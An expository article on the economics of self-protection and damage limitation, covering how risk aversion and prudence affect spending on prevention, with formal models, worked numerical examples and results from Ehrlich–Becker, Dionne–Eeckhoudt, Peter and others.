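# Risk aversion, prudence and optimal self-protection against catastrophic loss

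## Spending to make a loss less likely or less severe

Apart from buying insurance, people can spend money to make a loss less likely, which economists call self-protection or prevention, or to make it smaller if it happens, called self-insurance or damage limitation. For example, a stronger lock lowers the chance of a burglary, while a sprinkler system limits the damage from a fire without making a fire less likely. The formal study of both began with Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), which analyzed both alongside market insurance in a single model.

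People who are more averse to risk spend more on making a loss less severe, at least in the basic model, but they do not always spend more on making it less likely. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024), a survey of the field, traces this finding to a short 1985 note by Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt, who showed that greater risk aversion can lower spending on prevention. Ehrlich and Becker had already suspected something similar, writing that the incentive to prevent losses "could be as strong for risk preferrers as for risk avoiders". Much of the explanation lies in when the person pays for prevention.

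### Risk aversion and prudence

Economists usually describe choice under risk with expected utility. A function u gives the utility of each level of wealth w. For each option, the person multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total.

A risk-averse person prefers having 100 for certain to a coin toss that leaves them with either 50 or 150, and likewise prefers the average outcome of any other gamble to the gamble itself. Under expected utility, this means that the utility function u flattens as wealth rises (its second derivative u″ is negative), so the step from 50 to 100 adds more utility than the step from 100 to 150. If u is the natural logarithm, the toss is worth the same as a sure 86.6. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and choice*, credit this characterisation to John Pratt's work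 of 1964. It also gives a way to rank people by risk aversion. One person is more risk-averse than another if their utility function is an increasing concave transformation of the other's, which makes it more curved.

Prudence concerns where in the range of outcomes a risk falls. Suppose someone with 100 faces two nuisances, a sure loss of 20 and a fair bet that adds or removes 20, and a coin decides when each arrives. Under arrangement A, heads brings the loss and tails brings the bet. Under arrangement B, heads brings both and tails brings neither. Arrangement A leaves the person with 80 three times in four and with 120 otherwise; arrangement B leaves 100 three times in four and 60 otherwise. Both have a mean of 90 and a variance of 300, yet a prudent person prefers A, because B piles the bet on top of the loss. The difference in expected utility between them is

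¼ [u(120) − 3u(100) + 3u(80) − u(60)],

which is positive whenever the third derivative u‴ is positive. Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2013), in *The Value of Risk Reduction*, use a lottery of the same form in which the sure loss falls on wealth and the bet on health.

According to Peter, the name "prudence" comes from Miles Kimball, who in 1990 linked a positive u‴ to saving more when future income is uncertain. Others had called the same property downside risk aversion ten years earlier. Kimball measured its strength by the ratio −u‴/u″, known as absolute prudence. A person can be risk-averse without being prudent. Quadratic utility, for example, has a negative second derivative and a third derivative of zero, so someone with this utility is indifferent between A and B. Someone with logarithmic utility is both risk-averse and prudent.

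### The two-state model

In Ehrlich and Becker's model, a person with wealth w either suffers a loss L, with probability p, or does not. The person can spend an amount e beforehand.

If the spending limits damage, the loss becomes a decreasing function L(e) while the probability stays fixed, and the person chooses e to maximise

p u(w − e − L(e)) + (1 − p) u(w − e).

If the spending goes on prevention, the probability becomes a decreasing function p(e) while the loss stays fixed, and the person maximises

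p(e) u(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e)) u(w − e).

Everyday measures are fairly easy to classify as prevention or damage limitation. In *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich count seat belts as damage limitation and bars on windows as prevention. In health, a good diet makes illness less likely, while regular monitoring catches a serious illness early and makes it less severe. An AI developer practises prevention by testing a new model for dangerous behaviour and holding it back if it fails. A power company limits damage by keeping manual controls ready, so that a failure of the AI system running its grid causes a shorter blackout. Many measures do both. Good brakes, for example, make a crash less likely and less violent.

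For example, a person has 100 and faces a 10% chance of losing 60. They can pay 3 to halve either the probability or the loss. Either purchase reduces the expected loss by 3, so average wealth is 94 whether they buy one or neither.

| Action | Chance of loss | Wealth if no loss | Wealth after a loss | Variance of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 100 | 40 | 324 |
| Prevention | 5% | 97 | 37 | 171 |
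| Damage limitation | 10% | 97 | 67 | 81 |

Damage limitation moves money from the good state to the bad one, much as insurance does, and raises the worst outcome from 40 to 67. Prevention makes the worst outcome less likely but slightly worse, at 37 instead of 40. The variances fit a 1985 result by Chang and Ehrlich, which *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) restates. When damage limitation and prevention reduce expected wealth by the same amount, damage limitation always reduces the variance more. A risk-averse person will therefore keep paying for prevention only if it reduces the expected loss more than damage limitation does. At the optimum, the last unit spent on prevention cuts the probability of loss by a larger percentage than the last unit spent on damage limitation cuts its size.

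How much prevention should the person buy? Spending is at its best level when one more unit of money brings as much as it costs, measured in utility. Economists call this the first-order condition, and for prevention it reads

−p′(e) [u(w − e) − u(w − e − L)] = p(e) u′(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e)) u′(w − e).

The left side is the marginal gain, which is the expected benefit of spending one more unit. The probability of loss changes with spending at the rate p′(e), which is negative, so −p′(e) is the reduction in that probability from one more unit. The left side multiplies this reduction by the term in square brackets, the difference in utility between escaping the loss and suffering it.

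The right side is the marginal cost, the expected utility the person gives up by spending one more unit on prevention. It has two terms because the person is poorer by that unit whether or not the loss occurs. The marginal utility of money is u′(w − e) if the person escapes the loss and u′(w − e − L) if the loss happens anyway, and each is weighted by the probability of that state. A risk-averse person values the unit more after the loss because they have less money.

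If, in the example, each additional 3 units of spending halves the probability of loss and utility is logarithmic, the marginal gain at zero spending is 0.0212 and the marginal cost is 0.0115, so the person starts spending. At 3 units, both equal 0.0111, so the person stops.

The condition identifies the best choice only if expected utility rises to a single peak as spending grows. Peter warns that the usual assumptions of risk aversion and diminishing returns to prevention do not guarantee a single peak. Most of the literature adds an assumption that guarantees one.

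### Money spent in every state

Ehrlich and Becker distinguish prevention from insurance by noting that money spent on prevention "decreases income in all states equally" and does not change the size of the loss. Someone who buys a burglar alarm and is still burgled loses both the jewellery and the price of the alarm. Crainich and colleagues trace the unclear link between risk aversion and prevention to this effect. Paying for protection makes the outcome worse if the bad event still occurs, which someone who fears the worst outcome has reason to dislike.

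Greater risk aversion therefore affects both sides of the first-order condition, changing the value of escaping the loss and how much the person minds being a unit poorer after it happens. Spending to limit the damage creates no such conflict, because its benefit comes in the state where the person is poorest. Each unit is worth spending only if it reduces the loss by more than one unit, so on balance the spending always leaves the victim better off.

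Money spent in advance on prevention, such as an alarm or a safety test, reduces a person's wealth whether or not the loss occurs. Some other kinds of prevention do not. Peter describes a model by Liu and colleagues in which someone hires a lawyer who collects a fee only after winning. The client pays no fee after a defeat and is left with w − L, so trying harder to win does not leave the client poorer if the case is lost. Theories of employment contracts often treat the cost as effort, which the worker dislikes but which does not reduce the worker's wealth.

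Real losses also vary in size. When a loss can be large or small, an activity might turn some large losses into small ones. Peter still counts this as self-protection, provided the total probability of a loss does not rise. If it did, some people who prefer more money to less would see no benefit in the activity.

### What market insurance does to prevention

Ehrlich and Becker's best-known result concerns people who can also buy insurance. Insurance and damage limitation are substitutes because both reduce the loss a person bears. When insurance becomes more expensive, people buy less of it and do more to limit damage themselves. Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance and prevention can be complements, meaning that insurance can lead people to spend more on prevention, contrary to the familiar argument that insured people grow careless.

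Insurance narrows the utility gap between loss and no loss (the bracketed term in the first-order condition), which weakens the incentive to prevent the loss. But if the insurer can observe prevention and charges careful customers less, each unit spent on prevention also lowers the premium, which strengthens the incentive.

A risk-averse person who can insure the whole loss at a fair premium, equal to the expected loss p(e)L, will do so. Their wealth is then w − e − p(e)L whether or not the loss occurs, so they choose the e that minimizes e + p(e)L. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about average wealth, would choose the same e without insurance. Whether insurance raises or lowers spending on prevention therefore depends on whether the risk-averse person would spend less or more than this if uninsured.

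Insurance can either reduce or increase spending on prevention. In the example above, the uninsured person spends 3 and the insured person about 1.4. Now suppose the loss probability starts at 80%, and each unit of spending lowers it by about 2.5% of its current level. With the same wealth, loss and logarithmic utility, the uninsured person spends nothing, because a loss would still be very likely and the spending would leave its victim even poorer. With fair insurance, the same person spends about 7.3, because insurance removes the worst outcome and only the combined cost of premiums and prevention matters.

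All this depends on the premium responding to what the customer does. If the insurer cannot see prevention, or is not allowed to price it, full cover leaves the customer equally well off with or without the loss and removes the reason to spend anything on preventing it. Ehrlich and Yin think this case is more realistic for typical American health policies, whose premiums reflect the average risk of a pool of customers. When premiums are set this way, prevention and damage limitation are both substitutes for insurance, and a law that requires people to buy insurance may lead them to take less care of themselves.

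The basic pattern does not depend on expected utility. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) tests it under a rival theory in which people distort probabilities and value money in proportion to its amount. Insurance and damage limitation are still substitutes, and the link between insurance and prevention is still ambiguous.

### Willingness to pay for a lower probability

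Many studies do not ask how much prevention a person would choose. They ask for the most the person would give up for a stated cut in the probability of a loss, known as willingness to pay. For a cut from p₀ to p₁ it is the amount d that leaves the person exactly as well off as before:

p₀ u(w − L) + (1 − p₀) u(w) = p₁ u(w − d − L) + (1 − p₁) u(w − d).

The payment d appears in both states on the right, just as e does in the prevention problem. For the person with logarithmic utility, halving the 10% risk is worth about 4.2, although it reduces the expected loss by only 3. Halving the loss itself is worth about 5.2.

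The link with optimal spending is clearest for a very small cut. Willingness to pay per unit of probability is then

[u(w) − u(w − L)] / [p u′(w − L) + (1 − p) u′(w)].

The numerator is the utility gap from the first-order condition, and the denominator is the marginal cost from the same condition, both evaluated before any spending. Once the person has spent e, the same ratio applies with w − e in place of w. Dividing both sides of the first-order condition by the marginal cost shows that the person should keep spending until the reduction in probability from the next unit is worth exactly one unit. In the example, at a spending level of 3, one more unit reduces the probability by about 1.16 percentage points, each worth about 0.86 units to the person, for a total of about 1.

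Any change in preferences that raises this ratio therefore raises spending, provided expected utility has a single peak. Courbage and colleagues credit W. Henry Chiu with pointing out the equivalence in 2000. In *Comparative Mixed Risk Aversion* (2004), Dachraoui, Dionne and colleagues found that the effect of greater risk aversion, in a stronger sense of the term, changes sign at the same loss probability in the two problems. Finding optimal spending also requires the function p(e), which describes how much each unit of money lowers the risk. A survey of willingness to pay doesn't need this function, because the researcher states the size of the risk reduction.

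## Why greater risk aversion need not raise spending on prevention

Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* that greater risk aversion need not raise spending on prevention. They published the result in 1985, in a note that took three days to write, according to Peter, and is now the second-most cited paper on prevention.

Suppose a reference person with utility function u chooses e, the level of spending on prevention that is best for them. A more risk-averse person faces the same choice but has utility function k(u), where k is increasing and concave. If this second person's expected utility has a single peak, they will spend more than e when they would gain from spending one unit more, and less than e when they would lose from it. Below, g is wealth if no loss occurs and b is wealth after a loss.

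### Damage limitation

When spending limits the damage, g = w − e and b = w − e − L(e). One more unit of spending shrinks the loss by −L′(e), so it leaves a victim better off by −L′(e) − 1 and everyone else worse off by 1. The reference person stops where these balance:

p [−L′(e) − 1] u′(b) = (1 − p) u′(g).

By the chain rule, the more risk-averse person's marginal utility of money is k′(u) u′. At the reference person's chosen spending, one more unit therefore brings them a net gain of

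p [−L′(e) − 1] k′(u(b)) u′(b) − (1 − p) k′(u(g)) u′(g).

The reference person's condition allows us to replace p [−L′(e) − 1] u′(b) with (1 − p) u′(g), which gives

(1 − p) u′(g) [k′(u(b)) − k′(u(g))].

Because k is concave, it is steeper at the lower utility level u(b) than at u(g), so the bracket is positive. The more risk-averse person gains from spending more, whatever the probability of loss.

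### Prevention

When spending goes on prevention, b = w − e − L and the loss stays the same size. The more risk-averse person's net gain from one more unit is now

−p′(e) [k(u(g)) − k(u(b))] − [p k′(u(b)) u′(b) + (1 − p) k′(u(g)) u′(g)],

where p is the loss probability at the reference person's chosen spending.

The units of utility are arbitrary, so we can stretch and shift the more risk-averse person's utility function without changing any of their choices. It helps to do this so that both people assign the same utility to g and the same utility to b. Escaping the loss is then worth the same to both, and so is a small cut in its probability. The reference person's first-order condition equates the value of that cut to p u′(b) + (1 − p) u′(g). Substituting this into the net gain leaves

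p u′(b) [1 − k′(u(b))] + (1 − p) u′(g) [1 − k′(u(g))].

After the rescaling, k leaves u(b) and u(g) unchanged. Because k is concave, its slope must be above one at u(b) and below one at u(g), so the term weighted by p is negative and the term weighted by 1 − p is positive. Relative to the value of escaping the loss, the more risk-averse person dislikes the expense more if the loss happens anyway and less if it does not. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the loss is.

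The negative term arises only because the victim pays even when prevention fails. If payment is due only when prevention succeeds, as with a lawyer who collects a fee only after winning, the term disappears and a more risk-averse client always spends more.

### The same cut at low and high probabilities

Suppose a person has 200 and may lose 100. A cut of ten percentage points in the probability reduces the expected loss by 10, so a risk-neutral person would pay up to 10 for it at any starting probability. Someone with logarithmic utility would pay about 12.1 for a cut from 20% to 10%, which is the value of d that solves

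0.2 ln 100 + 0.8 ln 200 = 0.1 ln(100 − d) + 0.9 ln(200 − d).

For a cut from 90% to 80% the same person would pay only about 7.4.

Before any payment, both cuts add the same expected utility, 0.1 × (ln 200 − ln 100), or 0.0693. Paying for them, however, lowers expected utility by different amounts. With logarithmic utility, a unit of money is worth 0.005 to someone with 200 and 0.01 to someone with 100. After the cut to 10%, the person will probably avoid the loss, so each unit paid lowers expected utility by about 0.0055. After the cut to 80%, they will probably suffer the loss, so each unit paid lowers it by about 0.009. Dividing 0.0693 by these amounts gives maximum payments of about 12.6 and 7.7. The exact figures are slightly lower because each unit paid lowers expected utility slightly more than the one before.

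The table adds a third person, whose utility is −1/(2w²). This person has a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion, θ, of 3, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility. Halving their wealth makes a unit of money eight times as valuable to them, compared with twice as valuable under logarithmic utility.

| Cut in probability | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic | θ = 3 | Variance of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
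| 20% to 10% | 10 | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1,600 to 900 |
| 30% to 20% | 10 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 2,100 to 1,600 |
| 50% to 40% | 10 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 2,500 to 2,400 |
| 90% to 80% | 10 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 900 to 1,600 |

Willingness to pay rises with risk aversion for the cut from 20% to 10% and falls with it for the cut from 90% to 80%. For the cut from 30% to 20%, the person with logarithmic utility would pay the most and the risk-neutral person the least.

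Damage limitation produces no such reversal. If the loss probability is 20%, halving the loss saves 10 on average, and the person with logarithmic utility would pay about 14.6 for it. If the probability is 90%, reducing the loss by about 11 also saves 10 on average, and the same person would pay about 10.5.

McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1991), in *Paying to Improve Your Chances*, distinguish spending that resembles insurance from spending that resembles gambling. A more risk-averse person pays more to reduce a small chance of a bad outcome, as with insurance, but less to raise a small chance of a good outcome, as with a gamble. Someone who cuts the probability of loss from 90% to 80% doubles their chance of escape from 10% to 20%, but pays whether or not they escape. Gollier and colleagues similarly compare this to buying a raffle ticket, which raises the chance of winning at a sure cost.

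### Quadratic utility and the threshold of one half

Dionne and Eeckhoudt also worked out a case in which the reversal happens at exactly one half. Suppose utility is w − αw², with α positive but small enough that more money is always better. A larger α means greater risk aversion. Marginal utility then falls in a straight line as wealth rises, so the utility gap between g and b equals L times the average of u′(b) and u′(g). Willingness to pay per unit of probability, for a small cut, becomes

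L × ½[u′(b) + u′(g)] / [p u′(b) + (1 − p) u′(g)].

When p is one half, the fraction equals one and everyone with quadratic utility would pay L, however risk-averse they are. When p is lower, the denominator puts less weight on u′(b), the larger of the two marginal utilities, so the person would pay more than L. The excess grows with risk aversion because a larger α increases the ratio of u′(b) to the other marginal utility. When p is above one half, the person would pay less than L, and greater risk aversion lowers the amount further.

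People with quadratic utility care only about the mean and variance of their wealth. The variance is p(1 − p)L², which is highest when p is one half. The payment itself does not affect the variance because it is the same in both states. In the table, cutting the probability of loss from 20% to 10% lowers the variance from 1,600 to 900, while cutting it from 90% to 80% raises the variance from 900 to 1,600. In the second case, someone who was almost sure to lose 100 becomes less sure of what will happen, which makes the purchase less attractive to a person who dislikes variance.

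Variance alone does not explain how much people would pay. The cut from 50% to 40% slightly lowers the variance, yet the person with logarithmic utility would pay only 9.5. Logarithmic utility gives a different result from quadratic utility because its third derivative is positive rather than zero.

### Why prevention does not reduce risk in the technical sense

Economists have a stricter test of risk than variance. Gollier and colleagues trace it to Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970). Of two gambles with the same mean, one is riskier if every risk-averse person prefers the other. A mean-preserving spread makes a gamble riskier in this sense by moving probability outwards from the middle without changing the mean. The reverse is a mean-preserving contraction.

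Briys and Schlesinger applied this test in 1990 to protective measures whose price equals the reduction in expected loss. Courbage and colleagues report that damage limitation at such a price is always a contraction. For example, if someone with wealth of 200 has a 20% chance of losing 100, paying 10 to halve the loss changes the possible outcomes from 100 and 200 to 140 and 190. Prevention, as Peter explains, combines a spread at low levels of wealth with a contraction at high levels, so overall it is neither.

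Both parts appear when a person pays 10 to cut the probability of loss from 20% to 10%. Without prevention, they have a 20% chance of ending up with 100 and an 80% chance of 200. Prevention in effect splits the 20% chance of 100 into a 10% chance of 90 and a 10% chance of 110, which is a spread. It then merges the 10% chance of 110 and the 80% chance of 200 into a 90% chance of 190, which is a contraction. The spread adds 20 to the variance and the contraction removes 720.

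When the person pays 10 to cut the probability from 90% to 80%, the spread is instead larger than the contraction. Prevention splits the 90% chance of 100 into an 80% chance of 90 and a 10% chance of 180, then merges the 10% chance of 180 and the 10% chance of 200 into a 20% chance of 190. The spread adds 720 to the variance and the contraction removes 20. Every risk-averse person dislikes the spread and likes the contraction, so we cannot predict whether someone will buy just from knowing that they are risk-averse.

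Gollier and colleagues point out that a more risk-averse person always pays more to remove a risk completely, but does not necessarily pay more for a partial reduction, even a true one. More risk-averse people do spend more on limiting damage, because that spending moves money from the no-loss state to the loss state without changing the probabilities.

### The probability threshold

Jullien, Salanié and Salanié (1999), in *Should More Risk-Averse Agents Exert More Effort?*, asked, for example, whether more risk-averse drivers should drive more cautiously. For prevention, Peter reports, they found that greater risk aversion raises spending if and only if the reference person's loss probability is below a threshold. The threshold is the probability at which the negative and positive terms in Dionne and Eeckhoudt's condition cancel out. Solving for it gives

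p̄ = u′(g) [1 − k′(u(g))] / {u′(g) [1 − k′(u(g))] + u′(b) [k′(u(b)) − 1]}.

Both parts of the denominator are positive, so the threshold always lies between zero and one. Suppose the reference person is risk-neutral and ends up with 100 after a loss and 200 otherwise. A person with logarithmic utility spends more on prevention than the reference person if the probability of loss is below 38.6%, and less if it is above. For the person with θ = 3, the threshold is 28.6%.

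The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. If wealth is still 200 and utility is logarithmic, the threshold is 49.1% for a possible loss of 10, close to the quadratic case, and 11.3% for a possible loss of 190. It approaches zero as the loss approaches total wealth.

Jullien and colleagues also found that the effect of risk aversion depends only on how effort changes the net loss, which includes the cost of the effort. This helps analyze measures such as good brakes, which reduce both the chance of a loss and its size. In a 1998 result described by Courbage and colleagues, Lee showed that more risk-averse people spend more on such a measure if each extra unit reduces the loss by more than it costs. The victim is then better off for having spent the money, and the term weighted by p becomes positive.

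Thresholds also appear outside expected utility. Peter cites Konrad and Skaperdas (1993) on the dual theory, in which risk aversion comes from distorting probabilities. In that theory, greater risk aversion raises spending on prevention when the probability of loss is low and reduces it when the probability is high.

### Thresholds that depend on preferences

The threshold is hard to use because it depends on both people's utility functions. Suppose the loss probability is 26%, wealth is 200 and the loss is 100. For a small cut in that probability, a person with logarithmic utility would pay about 1.10 per percentage point, a person with θ = 2 would pay 1.12, and a person with θ = 3 would pay 1.06. Starting from logarithmic utility, a moderate increase in risk aversion raises willingness to pay and a larger one lowers it, because 26% is below the threshold for the first comparison and above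 it for the second.

The probability of loss also depends on preferences, because it is the probability that remains after the reference person chooses how much to spend on prevention. A person who faces a 60% risk but buys enough prevention to reduce it to 20% counts as facing 20%.

In 1990, Briys and Schlesinger criticized George Sweeney and Randolph Beard's finding that the loss probability must be small enough. They objected that how small it must be varies from case to case, and called the result "of little value". Peter is less critical, but he sees no obvious way to test the threshold result empirically. A researcher who observes someone's loss probability cannot tell which side of the threshold it is on without also knowing both utility functions.

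Peter (2020), in *Who should exert more effort?*, offers a test that needs only the reference person's utility function. It uses the share of the marginal cost of prevention that falls in the loss state,

p̂ = p u′(b) / [p u′(b) + (1 − p) u′(g)],

and compares it with one half. For a risk-averse reference person, this share is larger than the loss probability itself, because money is worth more after a loss. With logarithmic utility and outcomes of 200 and 100, it reaches one half when the loss probability is one third. Everyone with constant relative risk aversion and θ above 1 then spends less than this reference person if the loss probability is one third or more.

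The test can also predict higher spending. With exponential utility, for which absolute risk aversion (−u″/u′) does not vary with wealth, a more risk-averse person spends more if p̂ is at most one half and their absolute risk aversion is no more than double the reference person's. In general, the test requires a restriction on the third derivative of k. It is inconclusive for some pairs of people, and it still requires knowing the reference person's marginal utilities.

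Another way to remove the dependence on preferences is to use a stronger condition than greater risk aversion. Dachraoui and colleagues considered utility functions whose derivatives alternate in sign, which include most of those economists use. They found that a person who is more risk averse than another, more prudent, and higher on all the similar measures based on higher derivatives spends less on prevention when the loss probability is above one half.

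Dachraoui and colleagues showed that higher spending requires a probability of loss below one half, but such a probability does not guarantee it. Courbage and colleagues' description of one half as an exact switching point is therefore stronger than the result. For example, the person with θ = 3 ranks above the person with logarithmic utility on every measure, yet would pay less to cut the probability from 30% to 20%. The threshold for this pair is about 24%.

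When the possible loss is small, one half does become the switching point. Courbage and Rey (2008), in *On the willingness to pay to reduce risks of small losses*, approximated utility using only its first two derivatives. For a small cut in probability, this gives a willingness to pay per unit of probability of about

L [1 + (½ − p) A L],

where A is absolute risk aversion. If p is below one half, willingness to pay rises with A, and if p is above one half, it falls.

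A large cut in the probability of loss can be worth more to a risk-averse person even when the starting probability is above one half. Courbage and colleagues report that a measure has to be more effective when the starting probability is higher. The variance of the loss falls whenever the probabilities before and after the cut add up to less than one, so a cut from 60% to 30% reduces it, while a cut from 60% to 50% increases it. For small losses, a more risk-averse person would therefore pay more for the larger cut and less for the smaller one.

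This result applies to many everyday risks, such as a broken phone or a minor theft. For losses that take a large share of a person's wealth, the approximation is no longer accurate, and the threshold can be far below one half.

### Ranking people by caution

In *Self-Protection in the Expected-Utility-of-Wealth Model*, Sweeney and Beard (1992) define one person as more cautious than another if, with wealth and the possible loss fixed, the first would spend more on prevention whatever the relationship between spending and the probability of loss. Sweeney and Beard proved that no two people can be ranked this way, assuming only that the relationship is smooth and that more spending never raises the probability. For any pair, each person would spend more than the other under some such relationship.

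Two all-or-nothing devices illustrate this for people with wealth of 200 and a possible loss of 100. The first costs 11 and cuts the probability of loss from 20% to 10%. The second costs 9 and cuts it from 90% to 80%. A person with logarithmic utility values the first cut at 12.1 and the second at 7.4, so they would buy only the first device. A risk-neutral person values each cut at 10, so they would buy only the second.

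Someone who spends more than a neighbour on one kind of prevention may therefore spend less on another, even if neither person's preferences have changed. An insurer or researcher who sees only the spending cannot conclude that the bigger spender is more risk-averse.

### Wealth and the demand for prevention

Greater wealth can likewise raise or lower spending on preventing a given loss, even if people mind a risk of a given size less as they become richer. Economists usually assume this pattern, called decreasing absolute risk aversion. Sweeney and Beard (1992), in *The Comparative Statics of Self-Protection*, showed that the effect of wealth depends on both the probability of the loss and how risk aversion changes with wealth. Under decreasing absolute risk aversion, Peter explains, additional wealth lowers spending on prevention if the loss probability is below a threshold and raises it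 if the probability is above.

For example, a person with logarithmic utility faces a possible loss of 100. If their wealth doubles from 200 to 400, their willingness to pay for a small cut in the loss probability moves towards the risk-neutral value of 1 per percentage point. Their willingness to pay falls from 1.26 to 1.11 if the loss probability is 10%, but rises from 0.73 to 0.89 if it is 90%.

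Richer people often have more to lose, for example because they own a larger house. Peter's calculations with common utility functions suggest that people spend less on preventing a given loss as they grow richer. If the property at risk grows with income, he finds it more plausible that they spend more.

### How long a period the probability covers

Whether a loss counts as likely also depends on the length of the period considered. Peter uses FBI figures for the United States, which had about 1.4 million home burglaries in 2017 and about 142 million housing units, so the annual probability of burglary was just under 1%. An alarm lasts about 15 years on average. Over that time, the probability of at least one burglary is 13.8% if the years are independent.

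Both figures are well below the thresholds calculated above for a loss of half a person's wealth. With a higher annual risk, the period chosen can determine whether risk aversion raises or lowers spending. A risk of 5% a year is low for someone who pays for protection one year at a time, but over the 15-year life of an alarm it adds up to a 54% chance of at least one loss. If the remaining probability were still above the threshold, a buyer with logarithmic utility would spend less than a risk-neutral one in the two-state model. The same model applied to a single year would predict the opposite.

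## How prudence affects spending on prevention

With quadratic utility, greater risk aversion raises spending on prevention whenever the probability of loss is below one half. With logarithmic utility and outcomes of 200 and 100, a risk-averse person spends more than a risk-neutral one only if the probability is below 38.6%. Prudence lowers the threshold because spending on prevention leaves people poorer if the loss happens anyway, and prudent people particularly dislike risk at low levels of wealth.

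### An example with equal means and variances

Peter isolates the effect of prudence with an example. A person with wealth of 200 has a 65% chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to cut that chance to 35%.

| Action | Wealth after a loss | Wealth if no loss | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 (65%) | 200 (35%) | 135 | 2,275 | +0.63 |
| Prevention | 70 (35%) | 170 (65%) | 135 | 2,275 | −0.63 |

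The price equals the reduction in expected loss, so prevention does not change average wealth. It does not change the variance, p(1 − p)L², either, because the two loss probabilities, 65% and 35%, add up to one. It does change the skewness, which is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Without prevention, the person usually ends up 35 below the mean and sometimes 65 above it. Prevention reverses this, so they usually end up 35 above the mean and sometimes 65 below it. The worst outcome becomes less likely, but it leaves them with 70 instead of 100.

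To see who would buy, subtract expected utility with prevention from expected utility without it:

0.65 u(100) + 0.35 u(200) − 0.35 u(70) − 0.65 u(170).

This difference equals 22,750 times u‴ at some level of wealth between 70 and 200. Every prudent person therefore declines, every imprudent person accepts, and people with quadratic utility are indifferent.

Risk aversion makes no difference to the decision. A person with logarithmic utility is risk-averse and prudent, and would pay at most about 27.4 for the cut. A person with utility w − w³/150,000 is also risk-averse over this range but is imprudent, and accepts because their expected utility rises from 112.0 to 112.9. A person with utility w³ enjoys risk but is prudent, and so declines.

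In 1980, Menezes, Geiss and Tressler called a change of this kind an increase in downside risk. It consists of a mean-preserving spread at low wealth and a contraction at higher wealth that removes as much variance as the spread adds. In Peter's example, prevention splits the 65% chance of 100 into a 35% chance of 70 and a 30% chance of 135. It then merges the 30% chance of 135 and the 35% chance of 200 into a 65% chance of 170. The spread adds 682.5 to the variance and the contraction removes the same amount.

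The coin-toss arrangements that defined prudence at the start have the same structure. Moving from arrangement A to arrangement B is like starting with 120, facing a 75% chance of losing 40, and paying 20 to cut that chance to 25%. Gollier and colleagues make this point with a similar pair of lotteries that Mao published in 1970. Anyone who prefers A to B is prudent by definition and is also turning down the prevention.

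### Comparison with a risk-neutral person

Most prevention changes the variance as well as the skewness. In *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005) separated the effects of risk aversion and prudence by using a risk-neutral person as the benchmark.

A risk-neutral person spends on prevention until one more unit reduces the expected loss by exactly one unit, so that −p′(e)L = 1. Let pₙ be the probability of loss that remains at this level of spending, and let g and b again be wealth without and with the loss. A risk-averse person who had spent the same amount would gain from one more unit if

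[u(g) − u(b)]/L − [pₙ u′(b) + (1 − pₙ) u′(g)]

is positive. The first term is the average marginal utility of money between b and g, which we can call M. Peter rearranges the expression into two parts:

{M − ½[u′(b) + u′(g)]} + (½ − pₙ)[u′(b) − u′(g)].

The sign of the part in curly brackets depends on prudence. For a prudent person (u‴ > 0), marginal utility falls more slowly as wealth rises, so its graph lies below the straight line joining its values at b and g. Its average M is therefore less than the midpoint of those two values, and the part in curly brackets is negative. It is positive for an imprudent person and zero for someone with quadratic utility.

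The other part depends on risk aversion. A risk-averse person values extra money more after a loss, so u′(b) − u′(g) is positive. This part is therefore positive when pₙ is below one half and negative when pₙ is above one half.

When pₙ is one half, the second part disappears, so all prudent people spend less than the risk-neutral person and all imprudent people spend more. When pₙ is above one half, risk aversion and prudence both lower the spending of people who have both traits. When it is below one half, risk aversion raises their spending and prudence lowers it.

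The table shows both effects, in thousandths of a unit of utility, for a person with logarithmic utility who ends up with either 200 or 100.

| pₙ | Effect of risk aversion | Effect of prudence | Net gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.00 | −0.57 | +1.43 |
| 30% | +1.00 | −0.57 | +0.43 |
| 45% | +0.25 | −0.57 | −0.32 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| 60% | −0.50 | −0.57 | −1.07 |

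The two effects cancel out at 38.6%, the threshold calculated earlier for the same person. Prudence lowers the threshold by 11.4 percentage points from its value of 50% under quadratic utility. This reduction grows with the size of the loss. If wealth without the loss is still 200, prudence lowers the threshold by 0.9 points for a loss of 10 and by 38.7 points for a loss of 190.

### Prudence in everyday language

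Eeckhoudt and Gollier describe prudence and prevention as "opponents rather than allies". This sounds wrong because people normally call it prudent to fit an alarm or service the brakes. Kimball's own definition, which Gollier and colleagues cite, also describes a prudent person as someone who tends to get ready for risks in advance.

In the two-state model, a person can prepare for a possible loss by spending money to make it less likely, or by keeping the money so that they have more left if it happens. For example, a household near a river can spend its savings on better drainage or keep them to pay for repairs after a flood. Both choices are prudent in the everyday sense. A positive u‴ favours keeping the money, because marginal utility then rises faster and faster as wealth falls. In Peter's example, declining to pay 30 raises the worst outcome from 70 to 100.

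Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter (2016), in *Incentive Contracts and Downside Risk Sharing*, argue that a hospital patient or a food-safety regulator should be prudent, by which they mean averse to downside risk. Such a regulator would not necessarily spend less on prevention than a risk-neutral one, because risk aversion may raise spending by more than prudence lowers it if contamination is unlikely.

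### Separating downside risk from other changes

Peter describes a 2016 result by Denuit, Eeckhoudt, Liu and Meyer, who showed that any increase in prevention increases downside risk and may also bring another change. In the example with probabilities of 65% and 35%, there is no other change, so the choice depends only on prudence. When there is another change, a prudent person buys the extra prevention only if that change brings a benefit that outweighs the added downside risk.

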